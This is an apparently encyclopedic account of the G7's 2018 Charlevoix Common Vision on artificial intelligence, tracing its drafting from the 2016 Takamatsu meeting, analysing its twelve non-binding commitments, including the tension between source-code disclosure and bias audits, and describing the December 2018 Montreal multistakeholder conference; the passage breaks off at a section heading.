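# The G7 Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence (2018)

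## What the statement is and how it was drafted

The G7 leaders issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 9 June 2018, at the end of their summit in La Malbaie, in the Charlevoix region of Quebec. The G7 is a group of seven advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. The statement is about 660 words long, with two opening paragraphs on what AI might do for growth and for society, followed by twelve numbered commitments.

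The leaders committed to promote "human-centric" AI and its commercial adoption, safeguard privacy, encourage investment in research, support retraining for workers, get smaller companies to use the technology, and support open markets with a free flow of information. Half of the twelve commitments mention women, girls or gender, and none of the twelve sets a deadline or names a sum of money.

The Common Vision was one of seven topic statements that the leaders issued alongside the communiqué, the summit's main joint declaration. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto group that archives and rates the summits, lists the other six in its chronology *The Road to Canada's 2018 Charlevoix Summit*. They cover equality and economic growth, finance for development, girls' education in developing countries, gender-based abuse online, foreign threats to democracy, and the oceans.

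The G7 has no charter or common secretariat and takes no votes, as Peter Boehm, Canada's chief negotiator for the Charlevoix summit, explained in *The value of the G7* (2019). A different member holds the presidency each year, hosts the summit and chooses the themes. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the wording of summit statements beforehand, and every member has to accept it. Boehm thought the great weakness of this method was that one uncooperative member can spoil what all the others want.

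The resulting commitments are political promises and are not legally binding. Brittaney Warren (2018), in *T7 Recommendations Realized in the 2018 G7 Charlevoix Commitments*, calls them "politically binding", which means roughly that a government may lose face by ignoring one.

### From Takamatsu to Montreal

Japan brought AI onto the G7's agenda. In April 2016 the G7's information and communication technology ministers met in Takamatsu, their first meeting in 21 years. According to the policy group CAIDP, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had already urged the Japanese government to develop AI policies that could become the basis of a global standard. At Takamatsu, Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight principles for developing AI. The Japan Times (2016) reported that they included human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy, and that Takaichi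 found general support for further discussion.

The other ministers agreed only to further discussion. According to Tsuchiya (2018), in slides for a United Nations forum on the information society, they agreed that the G7 would lead international talks aimed at "non-regulatory and non-binding" research guidelines. The eight principles remained a Japanese proposal. *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the AI proposal as distributed material, separate from the charter, declaration and annex that the ministers adopted. In the transcript in the ministry's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi still calls on the G7 to develop AI principles with the OECD, the research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, and other international bodies.

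Italy held the presidency in 2017, and the ICT and industry ministers met in Turin that September. Their joint text, the Torino Declaration, included an annex on AI. In it, the G7 (2017) ministers credited the Takamatsu meeting with opening the debate and introduced the phrase that the leaders would take up a year later, a "human-centric approach" to AI, in harmony with "our laws, our policies and our values". The annex's four points are cautiously worded. The ministers acknowledged the importance of understanding the economic, ethical and legal issues, of noting the discussions under way on matters such as accountability and safety, of exploring ways to involve companies and civil society in regulatory questions, and of having a better understanding of how everyone might share the benefits and how workers would get the skills. Their only commitment was to continue the dialogue with the OECD's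 support.

Canada took over the G7 presidency for 2018. Boehm told the podcast host Colin Robertson that planning had begun in 2017, right after the Italian summit. Canada settled on five themes, which IISD, a sustainable development institute, listed as growth that works for everyone, jobs of the future, gender equality, climate and oceans, and a more peaceful world. AI came under jobs of the future, and at first it was barely mentioned. The Government of Canada's *G7 public engagement paper* on that theme names AI once, in a list with advanced robotics, 3D printing, synthetic biology and clean technologies. The paper ends with seven questions for the public on topics such as retraining, safety nets and talent, and none of them mentions AI. Boehm later wrote that the G7 conceived the Common Vision "in the context of preparing for jobs of the future". This origin largely explains why the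 statement contains so much about apprenticeships and labour markets.

The decisive step came at the ministers' meeting in Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018. Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, had paired that year's ministerial meetings, so that two sets of ministers met in parallel and then held a joint session. In Montreal, employment and innovation ministers met, and their joint session dealt with the effect of AI on jobs. Canada's employment minister, Patty Hajdu, and innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, co-chaired the meeting. The German government's site de.digital (2018) presented it as a continuation of the Italian and Japanese work.

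The innovation ministers agreed a statement on AI there, which the G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018) carries as an annex. It is a good deal longer than the leaders' text and has three aims:

- **Growth.** The ministers expected "market-led" innovation to benefit every member, and wanted policies that foster entrepreneurship, prepare people for changes in the labour market and keep data moving between countries.
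- **Trust.** They wanted safe and reliable applications, respect for privacy, ways to hold AI systems accountable, and guidance on when a human should intervene in an automated decision. Industry was to lead much of this.
- **Inclusion.** They wanted women, ethnic and religious minorities, disabled people, indigenous people and other underrepresented groups to have a part in developing AI.

The three do not have quite equal standing. The ministers described trust and adoption as "necessary ingredients for economic growth", and inclusion as critical to "broad public support for AI adoption". The text gives other reasons for trust and inclusion, but both also help the technology spread.

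By then, the phrase "common vision" in the leaders' title was already in use. The Government of Canada's official release, *G7 Employment and Innovation Ministers prepare for jobs of the future* (2018), described the ministers' statement as a step "towards a common vision for this transformative technology". The news report *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018) treated the vision as already agreed. It also reported that Jean-Yves Duclos, another Canadian minister at the talks, spoke of concern around the G7 table over the abuse of personal data on Facebook, a topical issue that month. The ministers also decided to hold an AI conference in Canada that autumn with companies and researchers. It took place in Montreal in December.

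### The sherpas and the summit

Boehm has given a first-hand account of part of what happened between March and June. The Canadians doubted that a communiqué was possible, because the members were so far apart on climate change, trade and Iran. They therefore chose to negotiate the seven topic statements in advance, so that their favoured initiatives would not depend on, or disappear into, a document "whose ultimate fate was unknown". In *Former G7 Sherpa Peter Boehm's Kananaskis De-Brief*, Boehm told Lisa Van Dusen that the sherpas first discussed and then negotiated the topic statements, finalized them subject to the leaders' approval, and left the communiqué to the end.

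The AI statement was probably almost finished by late May, eight weeks after the ministers' meeting. In an earlier interview with Van Dusen (2025), *Former G7 Sherpa Sen. Peter Boehm on Trump, Charlevoix*, Boehm recalled "tacit agreement" on the initiative documents at the last sherpa meeting, in Baie-Saint-Paul, two weeks before the summit. (Boehm spoke of six documents, but the published list has seven.) An academic conference sent a delegation to meet the sherpas, and its programme, Idées7's *La gouvernance mondiale à l'heure du doute* (2018), places that meeting in Baie-Saint-Paul on 23 May. Eight weeks is quick, but the sherpas had the ministers' text to work from and kept a good part of its wording.

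Boehm's recollections cover strategy and timetable, but not who wrote the first draft on AI, which government asked for which clause, or what anyone struck out. The only way to study those questions is to compare the published texts. AI seems to have caused little trouble, since Boehm has several times named the points that held up the negotiators without mentioning it. He listed climate, Iran, trade and the phrase "rules-based international order".

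On 7 June, the day before the leaders met, Canada and France published their own statement. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, Bains and the French research minister, Frédérique Vidal, reaffirmed the ministers' statement of March and called for an international study group on AI that would bring together government experts, scientists, and people from industry and civil society. The group was to work independently with a small permanent staff, and a task force was to report by the end of the year on how to set it up. This proposal led to the International Panel on AI. The Common Vision, published two days later, does not mention the proposal. Canada and France may have tried and failed to include it, or they may have preferred to start with just their two countries; the texts are consistent with either explanation.

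At the summit on 8 and 9 June, the sherpas spent two nights on the communiqué. The topic statements were waiting for release when President Trump, who had left early, disowned the summit's outcome on Twitter. In *Recovering G7 Sherpa Sen. Peter Boehm on Trump* (Van Dusen, 2019), Boehm recalls that the Canadians had just found mistakes in the French translation when they saw the tweet, and that they released everything at once, mistakes included. Trump also asked officials to remove his signature from the documents, but the leaders had signed only a souvenir scroll for the town. They approved the Common Vision without signing it, and the website of the Prime Minister of Canada says they "endorsed" it.

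### What outsiders asked for

Several groups tried to influence the G7 on AI that spring. Before the Montreal meeting, the technology companies' association ITI asked ministers to coordinate investment in AI research and education and to favour rules that protect consumers from "actual harms", in its *2018 G7 "Preparing for Jobs of the Future" Ministerial Meeting Recommended Outcomes* (2018). "Speculative regulation can chill innovation", it warned, and cautioned the G7 against getting ahead of domestic lawmaking. The think tank ITIF took a similar position in *How G7 Nations Can Support and Prepare for the Next Technology Wave*, a paper for the Canadian government. It argued that national law was adequate and binding international rules on AI generally unnecessary, that the G7 should limit restrictions on data crossing borders, and that forcing companies to open their source code to public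 scrutiny would hold AI back. It did want steps to ensure that algorithms do what their makers intend. The OECD's *Transformative technologies and jobs of the future*, a background report for the Montreal meeting, was less prescriptive and named a common approach to AI as one of four challenges on which the G7 could work together.

The ministers' statement and the later Common Vision seem to favour the industry's case, but that is not enough to credit lobbying by ITI and ITIF. Neither document calls for binding international rules on AI, and both oppose unjustified data localisation (laws that make companies store or process data inside a country) and some demands for source code. However, the ministers at Takamatsu had endorsed the free flow of information two years before, and in Montreal, Japan listed work against data localisation and compulsory access to source code among its existing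 policies.

The only systematic attempt to measure outside influence covers Think7 (T7), the academic conference whose delegates met the sherpas at Baie-Saint-Paul. Think7's *The T7/I7 Quebec Declaration on Global Governance* (2018) contains 17 recommendations, none of which mentions AI. In June 2018 Warren compared them with the 315 commitments that the G7 Research Group had counted in all the summit's documents, scoring each recommendation +1 for a full match, 0 for a partial match and −1 for no match. Warren found seven partial matches and no full ones.

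In this comparison, the AI commitments mostly came close to the T7's proposals without fully matching them. Warren rated the proposed strategy for public data security a partial match, citing the leaders' promises on data security research and privacy in AI, along with others on defending democracy. Warren found no match for the proposed cybersecurity guidelines, despite the AI statement's pledge to invest in cybersecurity. Warren also found no match for the proposal that a working group assess how rapid technological change affects trade, the environment and society. The nearest AI commitment, on open markets, addresses discriminatory trade practices but not these effects.

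Even the partial match is weak evidence of influence, since one shared component is enough for a score of 0, although Warren does write of "apparent T7 influence". Warren also noted that the method does not consider, for example, whether the G7 had already made the same commitment at an earlier summit or whether other groups had given the same advice. The timing also makes influence hard to establish, because the T7 presented its proposals to the sherpas at the same meeting where, by Boehm's account, the sherpas tacitly agreed on the topic statements. Nor was the comparison fully independent of the T7, as John Kirton, the director of the research group, sat on the T7's scientific organising committee.

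The Gender Equality Advisory Council, which Trudeau had appointed for the G7 presidency, published *Make Gender Inequality History* on 4 June, four days before the summit. Melinda Gates and Isabelle Hudon, the Canadian ambassador to France, co-chaired the council. Two of the report's recommendations on AI are nearly word for word the third and fourth commitments of the Common Vision. Both texts call for governments to "exchange information on workforce development for AI skills" and for women and marginalised people to be involved as "creators, stakeholders, leaders" and decision-makers at every stage.

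It is unclear whether the Council copied the sherpas' wording or the sherpas copied the Council's. The dates suggest that the Council did the copying, since the sherpas had probably settled their text by 23 May. But Council members had attended the Montreal meetings in March and could have supplied the language long before they published it. Another Council recommendation, on "safe, secure, reliable and ethical AI applications in the marketplace", closely follows a phrase in the ministers' March statement, so the Council seems to have worked from a government text on that point at least. At Charlevoix, the leaders adopted neither of the Council's more demanding proposals, which were a scheme to certify AI that complies with human rights and gender equality, and a professional oath for software designers.

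## What the twelve commitments mean

The twelve commitments complete a single sentence stating what the G7 leaders "commit to." Several contain more than one promise, which is why researchers later split the twelve into 23. The commitments follow no obvious order, with privacy coming up in the first, eleventh and twelfth, so they are easier to take by subject.

### Human-centric AI

Commitment 1 opens with a promise to "endeavour to promote human-centric AI and commercial adoption of AI". The leaders did not define "human-centric". Their preamble refers to the ministers' declaration at Turin, which speaks of AI in harmony with the members' laws, policies and values. Almost any lawful system would fit that description. Two days before the Common Vision, Canada and France had been more specific. In a joint statement published by the Government of Canada, they wanted human-centric AI "grounded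 in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". The Common Vision mentions human rights only in the preamble, among the challenges that AI might help to address.

Definitions of human-centred AI differ in what they would allow. Guest (2025) collects several that are in use in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*. A European Union version from 2019 rests on fundamental rights and human dignity, while IBM researchers use the term for systems that augment human abilities rather than displace them. If an insurer replaced its claims staff with software that treated every customer lawfully and fairly, the software could meet the European definition but would probably fail IBM's. The Common Vision gives no basis for choosing between them, though its promises on retraining suggest that the leaders expected some displacement. Guest doubts that "human-centred" distinguishes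 one kind of AI from another. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a technology appears to take over human mental work, which makes people central to all of it. Under this definition, what matters is whether a given system enhances, replaces or displaces people's skills.

Under the rest of commitment 1, governments are to advance "technologically neutral" approaches, which usually means rules that do not favour or single out a particular technology. They are to do this by safeguarding privacy, investing in cybersecurity and the enforcement of privacy law, informing people about the law, promoting industry's research on safety and data quality, and exploring other technologies that could protect privacy and transparency. These methods suggest that human-centric AI largely meant AI that handles personal data lawfully and securely.

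The leaders took this passage almost word for word from the G7 innovation ministers' statement of March. They added "the development of appropriate legal regimes" to the measures for safeguarding privacy, which leaves room for new legislation, whereas the ministers had mentioned only the enforcement of existing law. They also put "appropriate" in front of "enforcement" without defining it. In a smaller change, the leaders promise to promote human-centric AI and commercial adoption "and" to advance the methods, which in March were a means of promoting both. Neither text has a rule for conflicts between human-centric AI and commercial adoption.

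### Privacy and security

Commitment 11 is the firmest of the twelve because it mostly commits governments to making companies obey rules that already bind them. The leaders promise to ensure that the design and implementation of AI "respect and promote applicable frameworks" for privacy and data protection. The word "applicable" means that the standard varies by member, and the leaders did not promise a common minimum. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had begun to apply two weeks before the summit, while the United States had no general federal privacy law, so a product that satisfied commitment 11 in one member could breach it in another.

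The French text, the G7's *Vision commune de Charlevoix sur l'avenir de l'intelligence artificielle*, is plainer here. It requires AI applications to conform to the established frameworks and does not mention promoting them. It is hard to see how a product's design could promote a law.

In commitment 1, governments promise to inform people about existing national law, including how it allows AI systems to use their personal data. The promise does not extend to telling a person whether a particular bank or employer has put their records through an AI system.

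In commitment 10, the leaders encourage initiatives, including industry's own, to improve digital security in AI, cloud services and the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet). These initiatives would rely on voluntary codes of conduct, standards or guidelines, and the sharing of best practices. The commitment sets no minimum level of security and no consequences for companies that ignore the codes. The French version seems to contain a mistranslation, because it encourages the creation of technologies such as the Internet of Things, while the English encourages making them secure.

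### Trust, safety and dialogue

In commitment 2 the leaders promise to promote investment in AI research that generates public trust, and to encourage industry to invest in AI that supports growth and women's economic empowerment "while addressing" a list of problems: accountability, assurance (evidence that a system does what it should), liability, security, safety, "gender and other biases" and potential misuse. This is the statement's fullest list of the risks of AI. It leaves industry to deal with them, and governments promise only to encourage industry to do so. The leaders did not explain what would count as addressing any of these problems, although delegates at the Montreal conference discussed accountability that December.

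In these commitments, trust is something the public feels. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, so a government could in principle raise trust through publicity without making any system safer. In March, the ministers had listed public awareness of AI's benefits among the ways to encourage trust. The leaders give no test for whether a system deserves trust.

Commitment 5 is to facilitate multistakeholder dialogue, meaning talks that include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, on "how to advance AI innovation to increase trust and adoption". That wording presupposes that innovation should advance, although the talks are also meant to inform future policy and could presumably cover other questions. In March the ministers had given the OECD the role of convening such talks, but the leaders did not name a convener.

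In Commitment 6, the leaders support efforts to promote trust in AI, with particular attention to harmful stereotypes and gender equality. They also promise to foster initiatives on safety and transparency and provide guidance on human intervention in automated decisions. "Transparency" could mean telling people that they are dealing with a machine, explaining a decision to the person affected, publishing test results, or letting inspectors examine the program. These would require very different things of a company, and the leaders did not choose among them. The English wording could mean that either governments or the initiatives should provide the guidance on human intervention. In the French text, the initiatives provide it. The ministers had also assigned it to the initiatives in March, adding that industry in particular should lead them.

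### Skills and work

Commitments 3 and 8 overlap, but Commitment 3 focuses on learning, while Commitment 8 covers employment more broadly. In Commitment 3, the leaders support lifelong education and retraining, and promise to exchange information on how to develop AI skills, through apprenticeships, computer science and the other sciences, "especially for women, girls and those at risk of being left behind". Commitment 8 promotes "active labour market policies", programmes that move people into work, such as training, job-search help and wage subsidies. It also calls for policies to bring more women and people from underrepresented groups into the labour force.

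Governments already measure labour force participation, so commitment 8 is one of the easier promises to check. But the leaders did not say how large the increase should be, and AI would be only one of many influences on participation.

Both commitments address workers' skills but not their income or bargaining position. In March, the employment ministers had discussed social protection for people in non-standard jobs and good working conditions on digital platforms, and had set up a task force to consider how labour standards might be modernised. The leaders' AI statement includes none of this. It supports training for a warehouse worker who loses a job to automation, but not income during the course or a say in how the employer introduces the machines.

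### Inclusion

Commitment 4 goes furthest of the six that mention women or gender (2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9). In it, the leaders promise to "support and involve" women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals at every stage of AI development and use, including as creators and decision-makers. They do not say whether this applies to AI that governments build or buy, AI that companies build, or both. If it applies to companies, governments would need a way to influence whom those companies hire and promote, which the commitment does not provide.

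In March, the ministers had been more specific about whom to include, naming women, LGBTQ people, ethnic and religious groups, people with disabilities, seniors, young people and indigenous people. In June, commitment 4 names only women and covers everyone else with the words "underrepresented" and "marginalized". The leaders' preamble mentions older and disabled people as people whom AI might empower, but the June text does not mention LGBTQ or indigenous people anywhere. It does, however, describe a larger role for the people it covers. In March the ministers endorsed efforts, notably industry's, to bring social groups into discussions about AI, while the June text refers to these people as leaders and decision-makers.

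Commitment 9 encourages investment in AI to create opportunities for all, and especially to give "greater support and options for unpaid caregivers", most of whom, the leaders note, are women. The ministers' AI statement does not mention caregivers. The commitment could mean devices that make caregiving easier, software that helps caregivers find flexible paid jobs, or something else. A government that funded any of these could claim to have acted on it.

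### Business adoption and open markets

In commitment 7, the leaders promise to promote AI use by companies, particularly small and medium-sized ones and those outside the technology sector. They left out all the ministers' suggestions for doing this, which included access to capital, incentives for smaller firms and the removal of unjustifiable regulatory barriers. The commitment includes no condition about safety or rights, so any safeguard has to come from the other eleven commitments.

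Commitment 12 is to support an open and fair market, including the free flow of information, while respecting privacy frameworks. The leaders intend to do this by "addressing discriminatory trade practices", such as forced technology transfer, "unjustified" data localisation requirements and source code disclosure. They also recognise the need to protect intellectual property. The text does not define when a localisation requirement is unjustified. If a country required health records to be stored domestically, it could defend the rule by citing the commitment's reference to privacy, while a foreign cloud company could oppose it by citing the free flow of information.

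The clause on source code differs markedly from the ministers' March version. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and companies often guard it as a trade secret. In March the ministers opposed only "generally applicable" policies that require disclosure of mass-market software's source code as a condition of market access. They also recognised that governments have a legitimate interest in assessing the security of such products. The G7 (2017) ministers had used almost identical wording at Turin. In June the leaders dropped the restriction to mass-market software, the phrase about market access and the acknowledgement of governments' interest in security.

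The French version omits data localisation, along with the word "unjustified", and lists the disclosure of source code without qualification. These differences may not be deliberate, since Boehm recalled that the Canadians released the French texts with known mistakes.

### An illustration: the source code of a hiring system

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company sells software that ranks job applicants. A regulator suspects that the software ranks women below equally qualified men, and orders the company to hand over the source code so that specialists can check it for bias. The regulator can cite commitment 6, in which the leaders favour transparency and want to counter harmful stereotypes. The company can cite commitment 12, in which the leaders list source code disclosure among discriminatory trade practices.

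The two commitments are compatible if commitment 12 concerns only the abuse of disclosure for commercial advantage. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, explains that trade negotiators' stated concern is forced technology transfer, where a government lets a foreign company into its market only if the company gives up valuable secrets, perhaps to a local partner. A regulator is not forcing technology transfer if it needs the code for an investigation, keeps it confidential and makes the same demand of domestic and foreign companies. The word "discriminatory" supports this interpretation of commitment 12. The grammar also partly supports it, because "unjustified" can apply to source code disclosure as well as to data localisation.

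Canada, the United States and Mexico wrote a rule of this sort into the trade agreement they concluded the same year. Under Article 19.16 of the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, no party may require access to source code as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software. A regulator or court may still require a company to make the code available for a specific investigation, inspection or judicial proceeding, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The G7 (2021) trade ministers later also objected to compulsory access to source code as a condition of market access, but added that governments must keep enough flexibility for "legitimate regulatory goals, including health and safety".

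But commitment 12 can also mean what it first appears to mean, that disclosure of source code is itself a discriminatory practice. The leaders included no exception for regulators, and they left out the one the ministers had made in March for assessing security, which would not clearly have covered a check for bias anyway. On this reading, the regulator's order is something the leaders promised to act against, and commitments 6 and 12 conflict.

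The first interpretation is more plausible, because the second would commit the G7 to opposing an ordinary investigative power that two of its members were preserving in a treaty. But the first interpretation depends on limits that are in other G7 and treaty texts and not in the Common Vision. The commitments are not legally binding, so no court will rule on the matter, and each government can adopt the interpretation that suits it.

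The conflict is harder to avoid if the regulator has no particular suspicion but requires every hiring system to pass a code audit before anyone may sell it. Disclosure is then a condition of market access, even though the purpose is still to find bias. Irion argues that source code clauses in trade agreements stand in the way of general audit laws like this one, and that their special exceptions cover government bodies but not academics, journalists or other independent experts. A government might still defend its law under a treaty's general exceptions for public policy, but it would have to prove its case. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, adds in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that a regulator may need to see the code before it can establish grounds for a specific investigation. BSA, which represents software companies, wants the USMCA to keep prohibiting compulsory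 disclosure of source code and algorithms for market access, which it classes as forced technology transfer. The dispute is still open. According to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), the digital trade chapter was under review in October 2026, with its legal rules unchanged.

The regulator may not need the code. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that reading the code often reveals little, because many systems can be assessed only in use. The regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings. That would remove much of the conflict, though perhaps not all. Irion notes that the interfaces through which testers feed data into a system are also written in source code, so a trade clause may protect them too. Examining the code also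 sometimes settles a case, as when American academics found the offending section of Volkswagen's emissions software.

### How firm the promises are

Four commitments open with "support" (3, 4, 6 and 12), three with "promote" (2, 7 and 8) and two with "encourage" (9 and 10). Commitment 1 opens with "endeavour to promote", 5 with "facilitate" and 11 with "ensure". Only "ensure" refers to a result, so a government can keep a commitment to support or encourage something even if that thing fails.

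The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out how the G7 Research Group identifies and rates summit promises. Under its rules for ranking verbs, a rater could class all twelve commitments as strong or most of them as weak, depending on the rule applied. The manual treats "support" as weak when it stands alone but "are committed to support" as strong, and all twelve commitments depend on the words "commit to". It also lists "promote" both among verbs that only sometimes create a commitment and among the ambitious ones.

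There is some evidence that verbs matter. In a 2020 analysis of more than 200 G20 commitments, described in the manual, John Kirton and Jessica Rapson found that the strength of the verb predicted compliance better than the other factors they tested. In the manual's figures for the 2025 G7 summit, the gap seems to be small, with 78% compliance on ambitious commitments and about 70% on the rest. The manual lists the second figure as 35%, probably because its formula halves the score as a penalty for low ambition. The 70% figure fits the reported average of 75% for all the commitments assessed.

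The strength of the commitments is easier to judge from what they leave out than from their verbs. The manual lists details that tell governments how to carry out a promise, including numerical targets, deadlines, money, a named body to do the work and a later review. The Common Vision has none of these. The March meeting produced firmer promises on a few points, where anyone can check whether they were kept. The ministers set a season for their AI conference, and Canada announced $3 million over three years for up to 500 student placements in AI, with wage subsidies of up to 70% for women and other underrepresented groups. On research, the ministers said members would endeavour to "invest", while the leaders undertook to "promote investment", which a government can do without spending anything itself.

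The commitments omit several subjects. None mentions military uses of AI, such as weapons that select their own targets. "Potential misuse" in commitment 2 might cover these, but it appears in a list of problems for industry. The leaders also made no promise about governments' own use of AI in policing, border control or welfare. Nor did they make one about the market power of the largest technology companies, although the ministers at Turin had noted that competition policy can deter anticompetitive behaviour. The commitments do not promise an explanation, an appeal or compensation to people harmed by an AI system, and the closest they come is the word "liability" in commitment 2.

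## The Montreal conference of December 2018

The one-day G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence took place in Montreal on 6 December 2018, in the last weeks of Canada's presidency. Its theme was "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI". The innovation ministers had decided in March to hold it, before the Common Vision existed, but it also served commitment 5, in which the leaders promised to facilitate multistakeholder dialogue on AI.

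Navdeep Bains, the Canadian innovation minister, hosted the conference. In October, the Government of Canada's *Canada to host landmark G7 conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced the date and noted that it fell in the same week as NIPS (now NeurIPS), the largest research conference on machine learning. NIPS also met in Montreal that year, so many leading researchers were already in the city.

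About 150 people took part. "G7 partners" selected them from companies, governments, civil society and research institutions, according to *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, the official page of Bains's department, ISED. They met at the offices of Element AI, a Montreal AI software company, according to the Government of Canada's press notice *Minister Bains to attend G7 Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). ITIF's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists the think tank's president, Rob Atkinson, as a panel speaker. ITIF had advised Canada that spring that binding international rules on AI were generally unnecessary. Ian Kerr, a University of Ottawa professor and adviser to the American privacy group EPIC, also presented a paper on accountability, according to EPIC's *Ian Kerr Presents at G7 Multistakeholder Conference on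 Artificial Intelligence*.

The G7 partners chose the guests, so the conference was less open than the word "multistakeholder" might suggest. Reporters could attend a midday panel and Bains's closing remarks, but according to ISED's *Le ministre Bains participera à la Conférence du G7 sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), they could not attend the plenary sessions or workshops. The official record of the day is the final summary report on ISED's conference page.

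The discussions had four themes: AI for society, innovation, accountability and the future of work. Experts wrote discussion papers beforehand, with disclaimers that the papers did not represent the views of the G7 or the governments involved. The participants' conclusions may therefore differ from the papers.

### Inclusion and innovation

The paper on inclusion, *AI for Society* (2018), starts from the concern that AI could amplify existing prejudice or exclude vulnerable people. Access is part of the problem, because if only rich countries or hospitals can get the latest tools for detecting disease early, the benefits of AI will be shared unequally even when the tools work perfectly. The paper recommends promoting applications that help excluded groups, raising everyone's numeracy and digital literacy, and widening access to training, databases, infrastructure and venture capital.

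The paper also accepts that well-designed AI may put people out of work. It expects governments to invest in new industries and retraining, consider "a broader social safety net" and modernise labour policies. The suggestion of a broader safety net goes further than the Common Vision, which does not deal with lost income.

Developers can also exclude people by accident. To prevent this, the paper recommends involving users more closely in designing and introducing AI, under adequate governance. It adds that AI can reveal bias in existing systems. For example, an employer might analyse its past hiring decisions and find that its recruiters had been turning down well-qualified women.

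Commitment 4 of the Common Vision focuses on who takes part in developing and using AI, while *AI for Society* gives equal attention to who benefits from it. Wide participation does not guarantee wide benefit, since a diverse team may build an excellent diagnostic tool that most hospitals cannot afford. The paper leaves the practical choices open and ends with questions about how to bring diversity into design, how to share good practice, and what governments, universities and industry can do.

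Innovation was prominent well beyond its own session. Bains had said in October that the conference would help to "explore business opportunities related to AI", and Justin Trudeau spent most of his speech at the conference on Canadian industrial policy. He announced up to nearly 230 million Canadian dollars for SCALE.AI, a Quebec-based group of companies, universities and other bodies that applies AI to supply chains. According to the Prime Minister's website, private partners were to match the money and Quebec was to add $60 million. The government expected this national programme, which committed no other G7 member, to create more than 16,000 jobs and add over $16 billion to the economy in ten years.

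### What accountability means

The leaders had left accountability undefined in commitment 2. *Accountability in AI* (2018) set out to clarify the term. Jason Millar, Brent Barron, Koichi Hori, Rebecca Finlay, Kentaro Kotsuki and Ian Kerr wrote the paper at the Canadian government's request, with support from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and Japan's communications ministry.

In general, they write, accountability means acknowledging responsibility for actions, decisions, products and policies, and being answerable for them. They found three more specific senses in the literature on AI. Accountability can be a feature of the AI system itself, which developers would achieve partly by making the system able to explain its outputs. It can mean determining which people or organisations are responsible for a system's effects. Or it can be a feature of the whole "sociotechnical system",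 meaning the technology together with the people and institutions that develop, buy and use it. The AI Now Institute's proposed algorithmic impact assessment is an example of this broadest sense. An organisation would examine a system's likely effects, much as many already do for privacy.

A product can be accountable in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose that software for ranking job applicants gives a clear reason for every ranking. The software is then accountable in itself, but if the rankings turn out to be biased, the developer and the employer may still blame each other. A court could establish who is responsible, but the wider system would still be unaccountable if nobody had the job of checking the software before the employer bought it.

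Millar and colleagues also discuss a distinction drawn by the World Wide Web Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet. The foundation uses "algorithmic accountability" for designers' responsibility to provide evidence of potential or actual harm, and "algorithmic justice" for the ability to provide redress for harm. It worries that too much attention to redress will distract designers from anticipating harm before anyone uses the system. Millar and colleagues accept this point but worry that too much attention to designers will distract from everyone else involved.

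The paper's distinction between trust and trustworthiness bears most directly on the Common Vision. Millar and colleagues define trustworthiness as how reliably a system fulfils its designated purpose as expected. Trust is appropriate when it matches trustworthiness. People who believe inaccurate news stories on social media trust too much, those who doubt sound scientific publications trust too little, and airline passengers trust about the right amount. Millar and colleagues attribute accidents with self-driving cars to excessive trust, because the drivers believed the automated system could do things it could not.

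It follows that "the goal cannot simply be to increase levels of trust in AI", although commitment 5 mentions only increasing trust. The proposed alternative is a set of accountability arrangements that help people trust AI as much as it deserves.

However, this definition of trustworthiness depends on whether a system fulfils its purpose, even if that purpose is bad. A system that reliably identifies peaceful protesters for arrest would count as trustworthy under it. The authors want ethics to have a place in design and governance, but a G7 government using their definition would need a separate test for which purposes are acceptable.

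Millar and colleagues also caution that transparency, which the leaders favour in commitment 6, does not produce accountability on its own. It lets outsiders scrutinise a system, but there must also be procedures and principles for acting on what they find. Publishing the error rates of a medical program, for instance, achieves little if no one has the authority to withdraw the program.

Two features of AI make accountability harder to establish. AI crosses borders easily, so a system may embody the laws and cultural assumptions of one country while people use it in another. It can also affect many people at once. The paper gives the example of a routine update to software that routes automated traffic, which could quickly redistribute risks among millions of road users. Existing liability and consumer protection law may be unable to deal with such a decision. The paper nevertheless warns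 against judging AI more harshly than the methods it replaces, whose harms people often examine less closely.

Respondents from Canada and Japan disagreed over regulation in their comments on a draft that had been posted online. Some thought codes of conduct would not be enough to prevent abuse and legal measures would be necessary. Others wanted non-regulatory principles, because AI was at an early stage and rules might hamper innovation. Another commenter partly bridged the two positions by arguing that voluntary guidelines can gradually become law in practice, as people come to treat them as the minimum needed to avoid negligence.

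Respondents also suggested independent audits, insurance, a body to approve some applications through a process modelled on clinical trials, and a way to stop a system immediately if it causes damage. One suggestion was to examine whether trade secret and copyright laws obstruct accountability. The clause on source code in commitment 12 raises much the same difficulty. Respondents also suggested managing the conflicts of interest of participants who stand to gain from widespread use of AI, which was reasonable because the conference was held at an AI company's offices.

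For the G7, the paper lists five possible steps:

- opening the planned Canada–France study group to other members
- endorsing or writing a declaration of ethical principles
- setting up a working group to share best practices
- holding a regular multistakeholder summit
- supporting national initiatives on accountability

None of these would have required governments to regulate. The paper ends with seven questions for the participants, including which AI systems need stricter accountability and when regulation is preferable to other methods.

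### The future of work

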